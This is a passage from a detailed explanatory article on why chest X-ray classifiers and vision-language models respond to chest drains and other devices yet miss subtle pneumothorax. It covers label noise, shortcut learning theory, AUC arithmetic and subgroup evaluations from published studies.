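# Why chest X-ray models notice tubes and lines but miss subtle disease

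## Chest radiographs, medical devices and the models that read them

A chest radiograph, or chest X-ray, is a flat picture of the lungs, heart and ribs, and it is the most common imaging examination in medicine. Since about 2017, researchers have trained neural networks to read these films. Some models give a score for each disease on a fixed list, and others write a report. Both types can respond to conspicuous medical hardware, such as a tube in the chest, and miss faint disease beside it.

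A patient with a pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) may have a chest drain, a tube through the chest wall that lets the air out. On a bedside X-ray, the drain appears as a bright stripe, while any remaining air may show only as a very thin line near the top of the lung. A model may identify the drain when asked about tubes but answer "no" when asked about a pneumothorax.

In *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, Kale and Bajwa (2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL, an open 2025 model that takes both images and text, on 150 real chest films labelled as pneumothorax. It reported a drain on 52.7% of them and a pneumothorax on none. The labels explain part of this, since some of the films were taken after treatment, when the drain was still in place but the pneumothorax had resolved. Google's MedGemma detected a pneumothorax on 35% of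 the same films, but that figure alone doesn't show whether it recognized the pneumothorax itself or relied on the drain.

### What stands out on a film

X-rays pass easily through air and poorly through bone and metal, so lungs appear dark and bone and metal appear white. Plain plastic would hardly show, so manufacturers build a strip of X-ray-blocking material into most tubes to let doctors check the tube's position on the image.

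*Chest X-ray Interpretation* (Gambato, Scotti and colleagues, 2023) describes the devices radiologists see on chest X-rays. A chest drain shows as a stripe with a small gap at its first side hole. An endotracheal tube, which connects the windpipe to a ventilator, has a similar stripe and should end about 5 cm above the point where the windpipe forks. A nasogastric tube, used to feed the patient or empty the stomach, runs down the midline and crosses the diaphragm. Central lines are catheters that enter a large vein, often in the neck, and end near the heart. A pacemaker is a small box under the skin near the collarbone, with wires that run through the veins into the heart. Researchers usually call all of these "support devices".

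A pneumothorax has no such built-in marker. When the patient stands, the air rises, and the sign to look for is the edge of the lung. *TIM* (2026), a paper on generating reports from a patient's successive films, defines the finding by this thin curved line between the air and the lung. The affected area is usually small. Radiologists outlined every pneumothorax by hand in the public SIIM-ACR collection, and Kale and Bajwa put the median outlined area at 0.8% of the image. A small lung nodule is hard to see because it is a grey spot among grey blood vessels, and a rib may lie across it.

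Very ill patients, who have the most devices, usually lie on their backs for the film. The air of a pneumothorax then spreads over the front of the lung, and there may be no edge to see. Doctors call a pneumothorax "occult" when the plain film misses it and a CT scan, which shows the chest in cross-section, finds it. *Occult Pneumothorax in Blunt Thoracic Trauma* cites earlier estimates that 30% to 68% of cases are occult, and reports 81 out of 113 at a trauma centre that gave every patient a chest CT. *Occult pneumothorax, revisited* describes a study in which three groups of radiologists re-examined the films of 44 such patients. The groups found signs of air in only 9, 10 and 4 patients, mostly an unusually deep, dark angle beside the diaphragm. No group found a pleural line in more than one patient. When a model is tested against CT findings, some of its misses will therefore be cases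 that no reader could have found on the film.

In *CheXthought*, Sharma, Long and colleagues (2026) had 501 radiologists and trainees talk through films while using the cursor to trace the areas they were discussing. Support devices came up within the first four points in 65% of cases and pneumothorax in 45%, but lung lesions in only 4–5%. Sharma, Long and colleagues attribute this order to how visible each finding is. Training probably contributes too, since *Reading chest radiographs in the critically ill (Part I)* tells doctors to identify every device before they look for disease. However, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Review of Artificial Intelligence for Automated Assessment of Lines, Drains, and Airways* that thin lines can be hard to follow on low-contrast portable films, especially where several overlap.

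### Why the undrained pneumothorax is the urgent one

A small pneumothorax may need only monitoring, but it can also become a tension pneumothorax, in which trapped air presses on the heart and the other lung and can kill within hours. A drain on the film usually means that someone has already found the air and treated it. Staff then learn little when a model flags the film, although drains can kink or end up in the wrong place and leave air behind. When there is no drain, the film may be the first warning.

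In *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021) found that films with a pneumothorax at a Munich university hospital were reported an average of an hour and a half after they were taken. An experienced radiologist needs only a minute or two to read a film, so most of the delay is queueing, and software that moved the right films to the front could remove much of it. But in the Munich test set, 507 of the 677 films with a pneumothorax on one side already showed a drain. A model could do well on those 507 and be useless on the 170 without a drain, where a faster report matters most.

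Devices can also cause the disease. Gambato and colleagues note that pneumothorax is among the most common complications of putting in a central line. When a film shows a new catheter, a doctor should therefore look for an untreated pneumothorax.

### Classifiers and report generators

A classifier begins with an image encoder, a neural network that turns the pixels into a long list of numbers. A final layer turns that list into one score per finding, typically between 0 and 1. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network until its scores agree with the labels on the training films. The user then picks a threshold, and the model flags every film that scores above it.

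A report generator also begins with an image encoder, but passes its output to a language model. In MedGemma, according to *PSF-Med* (2026), the encoder produces 256 image tokens, which correspond to a 16-by-16 grid over the film and go before the text. A pneumothorax of median size in SIIM-ACR has about the area of two grid cells. The language model computes a probability for every next word or piece of a word, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats, so what it has already written about a tube affects what it is likely to write next.

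Some systems use more than one film. *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) describes MAIRA-X, which Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic developed using 2.4 million studies. It writes the "Findings" section of a new report, covering nine types of line and tube, and can draw on the patient's previous film and report.

A classifier scores every finding on its list, but a report generator can leave a finding out, and a reader may then assume it is absent. Vision-language models (VLMs), the broader family that takes images and text together, can either write freely or answer a yes-or-no question, in which case the probability of "yes" serves as a score.

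### Where the labels come from

Most of this research uses four public collections. ChestX-ray14, from the US National Institutes of Health, holds 112,120 frontal films of 30,805 patients. CheXpert comes from Stanford, MIMIC-CXR from a Boston hospital and PadChest from a hospital in Alicante, Spain. Almost all the training labels come from radiology reports. For the three American collections, software extracted the labels from the text. For PadChest, physicians labelled about a quarter of the reports by hand, and a neural network trained on their labels did the rest. MIMIC-CXR includes the reports themselves, so it is often used to train models that generate reports.

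A label taken from a radiology report records what a radiologist wrote, often while able to consult the patient's history and earlier films. It can be positive for a pneumothorax that a drain has already emptied. Reports also contain mistakes. When nine radiologists reviewed Mayo Clinic studies for the MAIRA-X evaluation, they accepted the original human report without changes in 84.6% of their reviews.

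Drains are a further difficulty because neither CheXpert nor ChestX-ray14 has a label for them alone. CheXpert's label for support devices covers pacemakers as well as drains. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) supplied non-expert drain labels for some CheXpert films. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) used labels from the same line of work to train a drain detector for the rest, and kept only the films that the detector scored very high or very low. The detector reached an AUC (a measure explained below) of 0.84 on 60 test images. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) took the same approach for ChestX-ray14, with a detector that classified 97.1% of its test films correctly. Errors by such detectors carry over into any comparison of films with and without drains.

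SIIM-ACR marks pneumothorax with hand-drawn outlines, which avoids the problem of report-derived labels. But it isn't fully independent of ChestX-ray14. Rueckel and colleagues trained on 2,349 of SIIM-ACR's positive films and state that all of them come from ChestX-ray14.

### Sensitivity, specificity and AUC

Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of diseased cases a model flags. Specificity is the share of disease-free cases it leaves unflagged. The counts below are calculated from the rates Kale and Bajwa report for three models on 432 SIIM-ACR films with a pneumothorax and 432 without. Lingshu is a version of Qwen2.5-VL with extra medical training.

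| Model | Pneumothorax: flagged | Pneumothorax: missed | None: flagged | None: unflagged | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lingshu | 372 | 60 | 108 | 324 | 86% | 75% |
| MedGemma | 203 | 229 | 21 | 411 | 47% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0 | 432 | 0 | 432 | 0% | 100% |

Qwen2.5-VL classifies half of these films correctly but detects no pneumothoraces. In an ordinary hospital, where few films show a pneumothorax, the same behaviour would give an accuracy well above 90%.

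The AUC (area under the curve) measures how well a model ranks cases, without using a threshold. It is the probability that a random diseased case scores higher than a random disease-free one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. On 864 ChestX-ray14 films, using the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as scores, Qwen2.5-VL had an AUC of 0.586 and Lingshu 0.841. Qwen2.5-VL answered "no" for every film, even though its scores ranked them slightly better than chance.

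A model can also achieve a respectable AUC by relying on the wrong evidence. In the Munich set, drains were visible on 74.9% of films with a pneumothorax on one side and 12.7% of films without a pneumothorax. A program that detected drains perfectly but ignored the lungs would identify pneumothorax on that set with a sensitivity of 75%, a specificity of 87% and an AUC of 0.81.

### Four failures and their tests

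"Noticing the tube and missing the disease" can describe several different failures that are easily confused. They can occur in the same model, but a test for one may give no information about the others.

A model may predict a disease from the device used to treat it. The drain is then a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not the evidence a reader should use. Researchers can test for this by measuring accuracy separately on films with and without the device. One of the algorithms that Rueckel and colleagues tested had an AUC of 0.767 when the diseased films showed drains and 0.601 when they did not. On the imaginary film at the start, a model that relied on the drain would correctly report a pneumothorax. But it would miss a pneumothorax in a patient without a drain, and report one in a patient whose lung has re-expanded around a drain.

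A report may instead describe the device and leave out the disease. To measure this, someone has to compare the report with the film and count missing findings and missing devices separately. The MAIRA-X evaluation did much of this. Its radiologists recorded omissions separately from errors in existing sentences, and a language model then sorted the errors into those about disease and those about lines and tubes. Without separate counts, readers may wrongly blame the tube for every missed finding. One film in *CXR-LLaVA*, a paper on the report generator of the same name, shows a left pneumothorax, a left drain and fluid around the left lung. The model described the fluid but left out both the pneumothorax and the drain, so the drain can hardly have taken the place of the pneumothorax in that report.

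Some of the models' answers do not depend on the image. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) tested for this by repeating the same question after swapping in another patient's film, blacking out the region a radiologist had marked, or removing the film. LLaVA-Med, a medical model, answered "yes" whatever it received. A language model given no image scored 91.8% on a set of questions where every finding was present.

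Qwen2.5-VL always answered "no" when asked about pneumothorax, but its internal numbers did contain some information about the condition. Kale and Bajwa trained a simple classifier on those numbers, and it detected pneumothorax on SIIM-ACR with an AUC of 0.716. The model also missed all 432 films with fluid around the lung in their ChestX-ray14 sample, so its misses on films with drains are weak evidence that the drains caused them.

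A model may also leave out a finding because nobody asked for it. In *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) gave models the same input with a narrow instruction and with an open one, and counted only the cases in which the model reported the finding under the open instruction. In 64 written radiology scenarios, GPT-4o mentioned the dangerous second finding 8% of the time when asked for a detailed work-up of a nodule, and nearly always when asked for all significant findings. The gap between the two instructions ranged from minimal to complete across seven models. Shin compares this with an experiment in which 83% of radiologists searching CT scans for nodules failed to report a picture of a gorilla in the lung.

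However, the scenarios described the finding in words, so the model did not have to spot anything hard to see. The image version used stars and translucent discs pasted onto 12 pictures, two of which turned out not to be radiographs. These experiments are good evidence that instructions suppress reporting, but they do not show how a narrow instruction affects the reporting of a faint pleural line, which a model may well miss even with an open instruction.

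## Why training rewards noticing the device

A classifier can come to rely on chest drains to detect pneumothorax. Doctors treat many pneumothoraces with a drain, which shows clearly on the next film, and many of the labels come from reports that radiologists wrote after the drain was in place. Both the pneumothorax and the drain then predict the label, and the drain is usually easier to learn.

### Labels written after treatment

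A patient might have three films. The first shows a thin pleural line and no drain, and the radiologist reports a pneumothorax. A doctor then puts in a drain. The second film shows the drain and a smaller rim of air. By the third film the lung has re-expanded, but the drain is still there and the report reads "pneumothorax, drain in place". All three films can enter a dataset as positives, although air is visible only on the first two and the drain only on the last two.

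The software that extracts the labels cannot correct for this, because it never processes the image. The labeler described in *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) searches the summary section of each report for phrases on a list that radiologists compiled, then uses grammatical rules to classify each mention as positive, negative or uncertain. One positive mention is enough to make the label positive. In the resulting training data, 56.4% of studies are positive for support devices and 9.2% for pneumothorax.

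In *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (Oakden-Rayner, 2019), a radiologist reviewed samples of ChestX-ray14 and found drains on 80% of the films labelled pneumothorax. On many of these, the lung no longer looked collapsed. Repeat imaging probably adds to the number of treated cases, since 84% of the dataset's films come from patients with more than one study. Oakden-Rayner asked what models could learn from such labels "other than the appearance of chest tubes".

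Oakden-Rayner judged the pneumothorax label correct on 90% of the films overall but on only 60% of those without drains. The 60% figure rests on very few films, since the review covered only 50 from each class. If that figure is roughly right, the labels are least reliable on the films a model most needs for learning what air looks like. A network that recognized air perfectly would also fail to match the label on every healed lung that still had a drain in it, and training would push it away from the correct answer.

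### A model that detects only drains

Suppose, using numbers invented for illustration, that a drain is visible in 80% of films with a pneumothorax and 5% of films without one. A model that ignores the lungs gives every film with a drain a score of 1 and every other film a 0. In the pairwise comparisons behind the AUC, a tie counts as half a win.

| Diseased films | Higher score | Tie | Lower score | AUC |
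|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 76% | 23% | 1% | 0.875 |
| With a drain | 95% | 5% | 0% | 0.975 |
| Without a drain | 0% | 95% | 5% | 0.475 |

For a model with only two possible scores, the AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity, here (0.80 + 0.95)/2 = 0.875. The model does slightly worse than guessing on undrained cases because it ranks them below the few disease-free patients with a drain. Those cases make up only a fifth of the diseased films, so they lower the overall AUC only slightly. Real classifiers are rarely this extreme. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) reports an AUC of 0.77 on undrained cases for the classifier it tested, which must therefore have used something besides drains.

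Training usually minimizes cross-entropy loss rather than maximizing the AUC directly. If the model gives a finding the probability *p*, the loss is −log *p* when the label is positive and −log(1 − *p*) when it is negative. The loss does not depend on which part of the image produced *p*.

Suppose also that 10% of all films show a pneumothorax. A model that gives every film a probability of 10% has an average loss of 0.325 (using natural logarithms). A model that detects only drains can give 64% to films with a drain and 2.3% to the rest, which cuts the loss by almost half, to 0.177, without learning anything about lungs.

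Training still rewards learning the pleural line somewhat, because undrained pneumothoraces account for 43% of the remaining loss in this example, though they are only 2% of the films. Whether training removes that loss depends on how hard the faint line is to learn.

### Why networks pick up the easier cue

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder or changed conditions. The researchers trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using pictures in which stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network learned the positions, so it did well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than chance when the positions changed.

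An ordinary test set would not have exposed the problem. Developers usually split one collection at random into training and test films, so a drain predicts pneumothorax equally well in both. Geirhos and colleagues point out that cross-entropy encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor. Once a model confidently and correctly classifies the films that show a drain, they add almost nothing to the loss, even if the model has never used the air around the lung to classify them.

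Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish how well a feature predicts the label from how easily a network can extract it, which they call its availability. In one experiment they drew a circle and a square on each picture, and each shape's colour was a clue to the class. ResNet-18, an image network, tended to rely on the larger shape even when its colour was the less reliable clue. In related experiments on numerical data, deeper networks showed more of this bias, and purely linear models showed little. The comparison with chest films is loose, but a drain is bright and may cross much of the lung, while a pneumothorax usually takes up very little of the image.

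Other experiments suggest that an easy cue can also interfere with learning a harder one. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) tested the extreme case, in which every feature predicts the label perfectly, and found that networks used only the simplest feature. In *Complexity Matters* (2024), a simpler or more strongly correlated shortcut slowed the learning of the real feature, and the networks kept the shortcut even after they had fully learned the real feature. A model that can recognize a pleural line may therefore still respond to drains. According to *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), a shortcut also becomes more available as its correlation with the label rises.

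The most direct evidence on drains comes from *Beyond Distribution Shift*, in which Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) measured how many layers of a network an image must pass through before the prediction settles. At each layer, they found the training images that the network represented most similarly and used their labels to predict the image's label. The "prediction depth" is the layer after which this prediction stops changing, and a low number means an easy image.

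They applied this to a 121-layer network and two sets of ChestX-ray14 films with the same healthy patients. The mean depth was 53 when all the diseased patients had drains and 75 when none did. In the network they trained on the full collection, a cluster of films that settled in the early layers was visible after one pass through the training data.

That is good evidence that drained films are easier to classify, but weaker evidence that the drain itself is the reason, since drained and undrained patients may differ in other ways, such as the size of the pneumothorax. The researchers had also shrunk the films from 1,024 by 1,024 pixels in the public release to 128 by 128, which may explain some of the difficulty. A pleural line two pixels wide in the released image would then be a quarter of a pixel wide, while a thick tube might still be visible.

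Murali and colleagues also showed that a misleading cue does harm only if it is easier to learn than the real one. They trained networks on stacked pairs of pictures, with the real cue at the bottom and a perfectly correlated false cue at the top, then tested them with the top blanked out. A network trained with handwritten digits above clothing fell to 51% accuracy, about the level of guessing. When the top pictures were photographs of planes and cars, which are harder to classify than clothing, accuracy stayed at 99%. By the same reasoning, a large pneumothorax with an obviously collapsed lung may be about as easy to detect as a drain, so the shortcut should mostly impair detection of small ones.

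It might seem that more data would solve this. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, give a formula for when it should. They treat learning as compression, in which a rule costs some number of bits to describe, *L*, plus a number of extra bits for each training example it predicts imperfectly, *D*. With *N* examples the total is *L* + *N* × *D*, and the theory predicts that the network will settle on the rule with the lowest total. A simple rule wins when *N* is small. A complex but more accurate rule overtakes it when

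*N* = (*L*<sub>complex</sub> − *L*<sub>simple</sub>) / (*D*<sub>simple</sub> − *D*<sub>complex</sub>).

In an invented example, a rule based on the pleural line needs 20,000 more bits than a rule based on drains but saves 0.1 bits per film, so the savings offset the extra bits at 200,000 films. With fewer undrained cases, the saving per film is smaller and the network needs more films before it switches to the pleural line. Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images of coloured digits with small watermarks, and the networks switched features in the order it predicted. They did not test it on radiographs.

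The formula also implies that more data will not help unless the pleural line predicts the *labels* better than the drain does, which may not be true of labels from treated patients. Even when it is true, according to the theory, a network with enough data will move towards whatever combination of cues predicts best, including cues that hold only in the hospitals it trained on. A model trained on a very large dataset could therefore learn to recognize air and still be sensitive to drains.

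### The COVID-19 models

The best-known case of shortcut learning on chest films involved no medical device. In 2020, researchers published many models that appeared to detect COVID-19 on X-rays. Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee at the University of Washington suspected that the models were relying on something other than the disease. In many training sets, all the positive films came from one source and all the negative films from another, so a network could separate the two groups by any difference between the sources.

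The team trained models the same way as the published ones and tested them on films from elsewhere. Accuracy fell by half, according to the university's Allen School (2021). Saliency maps highlighted the lungs, but also the corners of the image and the letters marking the patient's left or right side. Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that the team then swapped the written markers between a positive and a negative film and found that the models' performance depended on these markers. The swap is stronger evidence than the maps because the researchers changed the suspected cue themselves.

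The results depended heavily on the choice of data and little on the choice of network. Training on a second dataset, drawn from a single region, did not prevent the drop in performance on outside films either, so a dataset can contain shortcuts even when its films have similar origins.

A letter in the corner of a film has no medical connection with COVID-19, so a model that depends on it should fail as soon as the lettering changes. But hospitals everywhere treat pneumothorax with drains, so a model that relies on drains may keep a high overall AUC at a new hospital and still miss the untreated patients.

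### Training on whole reports

A report generator learns to predict each word of the reports radiologists wrote. The loss for each word is −log of the probability the model assigned to it. The standard loss averages this over all the words, so "the" counts as much as "pneumothorax".

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that every report has 60 words. Half of the reports contain an 8-word sentence about a device, an average of 4 words per report, or 6.7% of the text. A 5-word sentence stating that a pneumothorax is present appears in 3% of the reports, an average of 0.15 words per report, or 0.25% of the text. Device sentences therefore account for about 27 times as many words as sentences reporting a pneumothorax.

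Word counts exaggerate the difference, because failing to predict a rare word adds more to the loss. A fairer comparison is how much the model could reduce its loss by learning from the image whether each sentence belongs in the report. The largest possible reduction is 0.69 nats per report for a sentence in half of the reports, and 0.13 for a sentence in 3% of them. The device still offers about five times the reduction, and it is easier to see. These figures come from the loss formula, and the actual reductions would have to be measured on real models.

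When a model can't tell from the image what to write, it can keep its loss low by giving high probability to the usual wording, which for pneumothorax is that there is none. In *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs*, Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019) counted support devices as present in 28.8% of reports, and pneumothorax as present in 4.1% and explicitly absent in 18.6%. A model that had learned only these proportions would write "no pneumothorax" and be right for about four out of five reports that made a definite statement about it. The proportions may differ in the "Findings" text that many generators learn to write, because the labels came from the summary section wherever a report had one.

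The way a model produces text can then turn a low probability into a complete omission. Many systems choose the most likely next word. If a faint line raises the probability of a pneumothorax sentence from 3% to 30%, the model has responded to the image, but the most likely continuation is still a statement that there is no pneumothorax, or a different topic. The finished report may be identical to one for a healthy lung. A hospital using a classifier could catch this film by lowering the threshold to 20%, but a written report has no threshold to adjust.

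Training on many findings at once may add to the problem. Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) argue in *RoentMod* that models trained on many labels from reports, or on the report text, tend to encode features that correlate with several diseases. Their example is a film taken with the patient lying down, which suggests a sicker patient. Such features are often easier to learn than the signs of each disease. Devices fit this description. A network trained on all 14 CheXpert labels, which include support devices, has to learn to detect devices, and its pneumothorax score can use the same internal features.

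*Looking at Radiology Report Generation through a Causal Lens* (Kumar, Shejole and Bhattacharyya, 2026) surveys such spurious correlations in report generators. It treats a report as the product of a radiologist's interpretation, which depends on both the image and the clinical context. This helps explain the imaginary patient's third film. The word "pneumothorax" in that report came from the patient's history, and the drain is the only trace of that history in the image. A model that has to predict the word from the image alone has little besides the drain to use.

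Kumar and colleagues' survey lists chest tubes among the cues that can correlate with a diagnosis without being a feature of the disease. They also warn about the scores used to compare generated reports with real ones. Patients in intensive care have more tubes and more disease, so a model can name the right diseases because of the tubes and still score well. Kumar and colleagues recommend scoring models separately for groups of patients who differ in such respects. They ran no experiments, so the survey supports this mechanism but doesn't show how often it occurs.

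### When the device is legitimate evidence

A radiologist who sees a drain also expects a pneumothorax and looks harder for one. DeGrave made a similar point about COVID-19 models that infer higher risk from a patient's age, calling this shortcut "not wrong per se". When two cues are correlated, even the best possible classifier makes some use of the less reliable one, so Hermann and colleagues counted only the reliance beyond that amount as bias.

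The invented figures show how much a drain should matter. Suppose that 3% of films show a pneumothorax and that, as before, drains appear in 80% of those films and 5% of the rest. A model detects a faint line that could be the edge of the lung or a harmless skin fold. If there is a drain, a pneumothorax is more likely than not if such lines are just over twice as common in patients who have one as in those who don't. If there is no drain, the lines have to be more than 150 times as common. Both thresholds assume that the line is equally informative with and without a drain. A perfectly calibrated model would therefore report the line in the first patient and might well not report it in the second.

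Ordinary cross-entropy gives a missed pneumothorax the same weight whether or not a drain is present, but missing an untreated one is much more harmful to the patient. A model can therefore be optimal by its training objective and still be poor at finding urgent cases. Developers can change the training to reduce the model's reliance on drains, but they then have to decide how much legitimate context to give up.

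None of this shows what a particular model has learned. In an example from Murali and colleagues, a white patch whose position matches the label misleads one type of network but not another, which ignores position. Image size, the share of patients with chest drains and the training method could all affect how much a chest X-ray model relies on the device rather than the disease.

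## Accuracy on films with and without a device

Most models tested separately on pneumothorax films with and without a drain did worse on the films without one. The size of the gap is less certain because it depends on which disease-free films serve as the comparison and on how accurate the drain labels are.

### An audit of one model's mistakes

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues studied a ready-made classifier, a 121-layer network that reproduced CheXNet, a 2017 model trained on ChestX-ray14. A radiologist on the team reviewed its false alarms and misses and noticed that many of the missed pneumothoraces had no drain. The radiologist then labelled the pneumothorax films in the test set by whether they showed a drain, and 80% did. The classifier's AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain, 0.77 for those without one and 0.87 overall.

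The team calls this problem hidden stratification. A class contains unlabelled subgroups, the model does worse on some of them, and the overall score doesn't show it. Drains were one of several examples. On bone X-rays labelled only "normal" or "abnormal", another network had an AUC of 0.98 for films with metal hardware and 0.76 for films with degenerative joint disease.

An auditor can miss patterns, so the team also tried an automatic method. A clustering algorithm grouped the pneumothorax films by the network's internal numbers, without using the drain labels. Drains appeared on 84% of the films in the cluster with few errors and on 17% of those in the cluster with many. On the bone films, the same method barely separated films with hardware from films without it.

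The idea for the split came from an audit of the same test films that were then used to measure it, so independent repeats matter. Murali and colleagues made their own drain labels. Radiologists listed terms such as "pigtail catheter", software searched the MIMIC-CXR reports for them, and a network trained on the resulting labels then labelled ChestX-ray14. With these new labels, they closely reproduced the original finding, though on the same collection of films.

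### When two subgroup scores are comparable

An AUC compares diseased films with disease-free ones, so two subgroup AUCs are comparable only if both use the same disease-free films. In that case the overall AUC must be their weighted average. If a share *p* of the diseased films show a drain,

AUC<sub>overall</sub> = *p* × AUC<sub>drain</sub> + (1 − *p*) × AUC<sub>no drain</sub>.

The audit's figures are inconsistent. If 80% of the diseased films show drains (*p* = 0.80), the weighted average of 0.94 and 0.77 is 0.906, well above the published overall AUC of 0.87. An AUC of 0.87 would require drains on only 59% of the diseased films. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues don't explain the difference.

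The 80% figure may be part of the problem. *Augmenting Chest X-ray Datasets with Non-Expert Annotations* (Cheplygina, Damgaard and colleagues, 2023) released a set of drain labels called NEATX. Two annotators without medical training studied guides to reading tubes, then independently labelled 3,709 ChestX-ray14 films that carry a pneumothorax label. NEATX keeps the 3,543 films on which both were certain. *Slicing Through Bias* (Olesen, Weng and colleagues, 2024) reports that these labels show drains on 49.5% of the men's films and 42.8% of the women's, far below 80%. The annotators may have missed some drains, or the patients in NEATX may differ from those whose films the radiologist labelled, since NEATX leaves those films out.

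A wrong value of *p* would not reverse the gap between 0.94 and 0.77. A later experiment avoided the problem by fixing in advance how many of the diseased test films had drains. In *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, a team in Copenhagen trained classifiers on CheXpert and tested them on three sets, each with 300 diseased and 300 disease-free films. All the diseased films had drains in one set, none did in another, and half did in the third. The team trained on four amounts of data, drawing three random samples of each size, and also tested the models on ChestX-ray14. The table gives the mean AUCs.

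| Training films | CheXpert: drain | CheXpert: no drain | CheXpert: mixed | ChestX-ray14: drain | ChestX-ray14: no drain | ChestX-ray14: mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.802 | 0.698 | 0.743 | 0.753 | 0.582 | 0.677 |
| 8,000 | 0.831 | 0.722 | 0.771 | 0.768 | 0.633 | 0.708 |
| 16,000 | 0.848 | 0.758 | 0.799 | 0.768 | 0.644 | 0.709 |
| 24,000 | 0.847 | 0.767 | 0.810 | 0.811 | 0.655 | 0.744 |

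With 24,000 training films, the average of 0.847 and 0.767 is 0.807, close to the measured 0.810, and the other rows agree to within about 0.01. Six times as much training data narrowed the gap on CheXpert from 0.104 to 0.080. On ChestX-ray14, the gap was larger throughout and followed no clear trend.

None of the disease-free films in this experiment had a drain. That makes the two scores comparable, but it also means that a model that detected only drains would score 1.0 on the first set and 0.5 on the second. The test also included no healed lungs with a drain still in place, so it doesn't measure the models' false-alarm rate on such films.

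### Large and small pneumothoraces

The gap might come from the size of the pneumothorax rather than from the drain. Doctors are more likely to drain a large pneumothorax, which is also easier to see. But the drain removes air, so a drained pneumothorax may be smaller than an undrained one by the time of the film. Finding out which effect is stronger requires measuring their sizes.

For *Impact of Confounding Thoracic Tubes and Pleural Dehiscence Extent*, a 2020 study from Munich, Rueckel, Trappmann and colleagues collected 6,434 films of patients lying on their backs and recorded drains and the width of the air gap. They tested CheXNet and a second algorithm, both trained on public datasets with labels taken from reports. CheXNet performed better on wider gaps, with an AUC of 0.722 for gaps under 1 cm and 0.818 for gaps over 2 cm.

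*Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* (Rudolph, Schachtner and colleagues, 2022) gives the drain counts for nearly the same set of films. Drains appeared on 72% of the small pneumothoraces, 76% of the medium ones and 72% of the large ones, so size and drain status were almost unrelated and neither can explain the other's effect. Drains also affected accuracy within each size group. When the diseased films had no drain and the disease-free films did, CheXNet's AUC was 0.593 for small, 0.483 for medium and 0.550 for large pneumothoraces. When only the diseased films had drains, it ranged from 0.801 to 0.875.

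Rueckel and colleagues conclude that the algorithms lose all ability to detect a pneumothorax in the hardest pairing, when only the disease-free films have drains. But only 13% of the disease-free films in Munich had a drain. For large pneumothoraces, the overall AUC of 0.818 is an average over four pairings, and the results for two of them are published. Removing those two leaves an average of about 0.74 for the others, in which both films have a drain or neither does. CheXNet therefore responds to something besides drains, but a drain on only the disease-free film is enough to offset that response.

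The Munich team also tested CheXNet on 563 upright films from an emergency unit, none of which showed tubes. These films are closer to the cases where an alert would be most useful. The model's AUC for pneumothorax was 0.719, compared with 0.889 in the original CheXNet paper. Trainee radiologists reached 0.964 as a group, and trainee doctors from other specialties reached 0.837.

Li, Dapamede and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models*, controlled more tightly for pneumothorax size. They froze eight large pretrained image encoders and trained a simple classifier on the output of each, using a balanced set of 4,758 SIIM-ACR films. They looked only at the smallest quarter of the pneumothoraces, which covered an average of 0.2% of the image. Of the 595 films in this group, 457 had a chest tube. Depending on the encoder, the classifiers detected 84–97%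 of the small pneumothoraces with a tube and 44–58% of those without one. Retraining the encoders as well raised the best result without a tube to 72%, but most of the others stayed at or below 50%.

The classifiers may have done better than random guessing on films without a tube, although Li and colleagues describe those results as no better. Their description would be right if the figures were AUCs, as a supplementary table labels them, but the main text reports them as sensitivities. A model that finds half of the diseased films is guessing only if it also flags half of the healthy ones. The overall AUCs of 0.87 to 0.96 suggest that these classifiers flagged far fewer than half.

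The same study also trained the models to outline the air, a task in which detecting the tube is not enough. If the air were more visible on films with tubes, the outlines should have been better on those films, but they were slightly worse for all eight retrained models. A ninth model, trained from scratch, had an overlap score of 0.248 on films with a tube and 0.308 on films without one, where 1 is a perfect match. All these scores are poor, but they don't suggest that the air was more visible on films with tubes.

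Neural networks can also detect undrained pneumothoraces. *Deep Learning-based Diagnosis and Localization of Pneumothorax on Portable Supine Chest X-ray* excluded every film with a drain, and both of its systems still reached an AUC above 0.94. This figure isn't directly comparable with those from the other studies because the patients and labels differ.

### Wrong labels and sicker patients

Errors in the pneumothorax labels are a more serious problem for the first study. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues report a positive predictive value of 0.90 for films with drains and 0.60 for films without. If these figures measure the accuracy of the labels, as similar ones did in Oakden-Rayner's earlier review of the dataset, 40% of the films labelled as pneumothorax without a drain showed no pneumothorax, and no model could be expected to rank those above healthy films.

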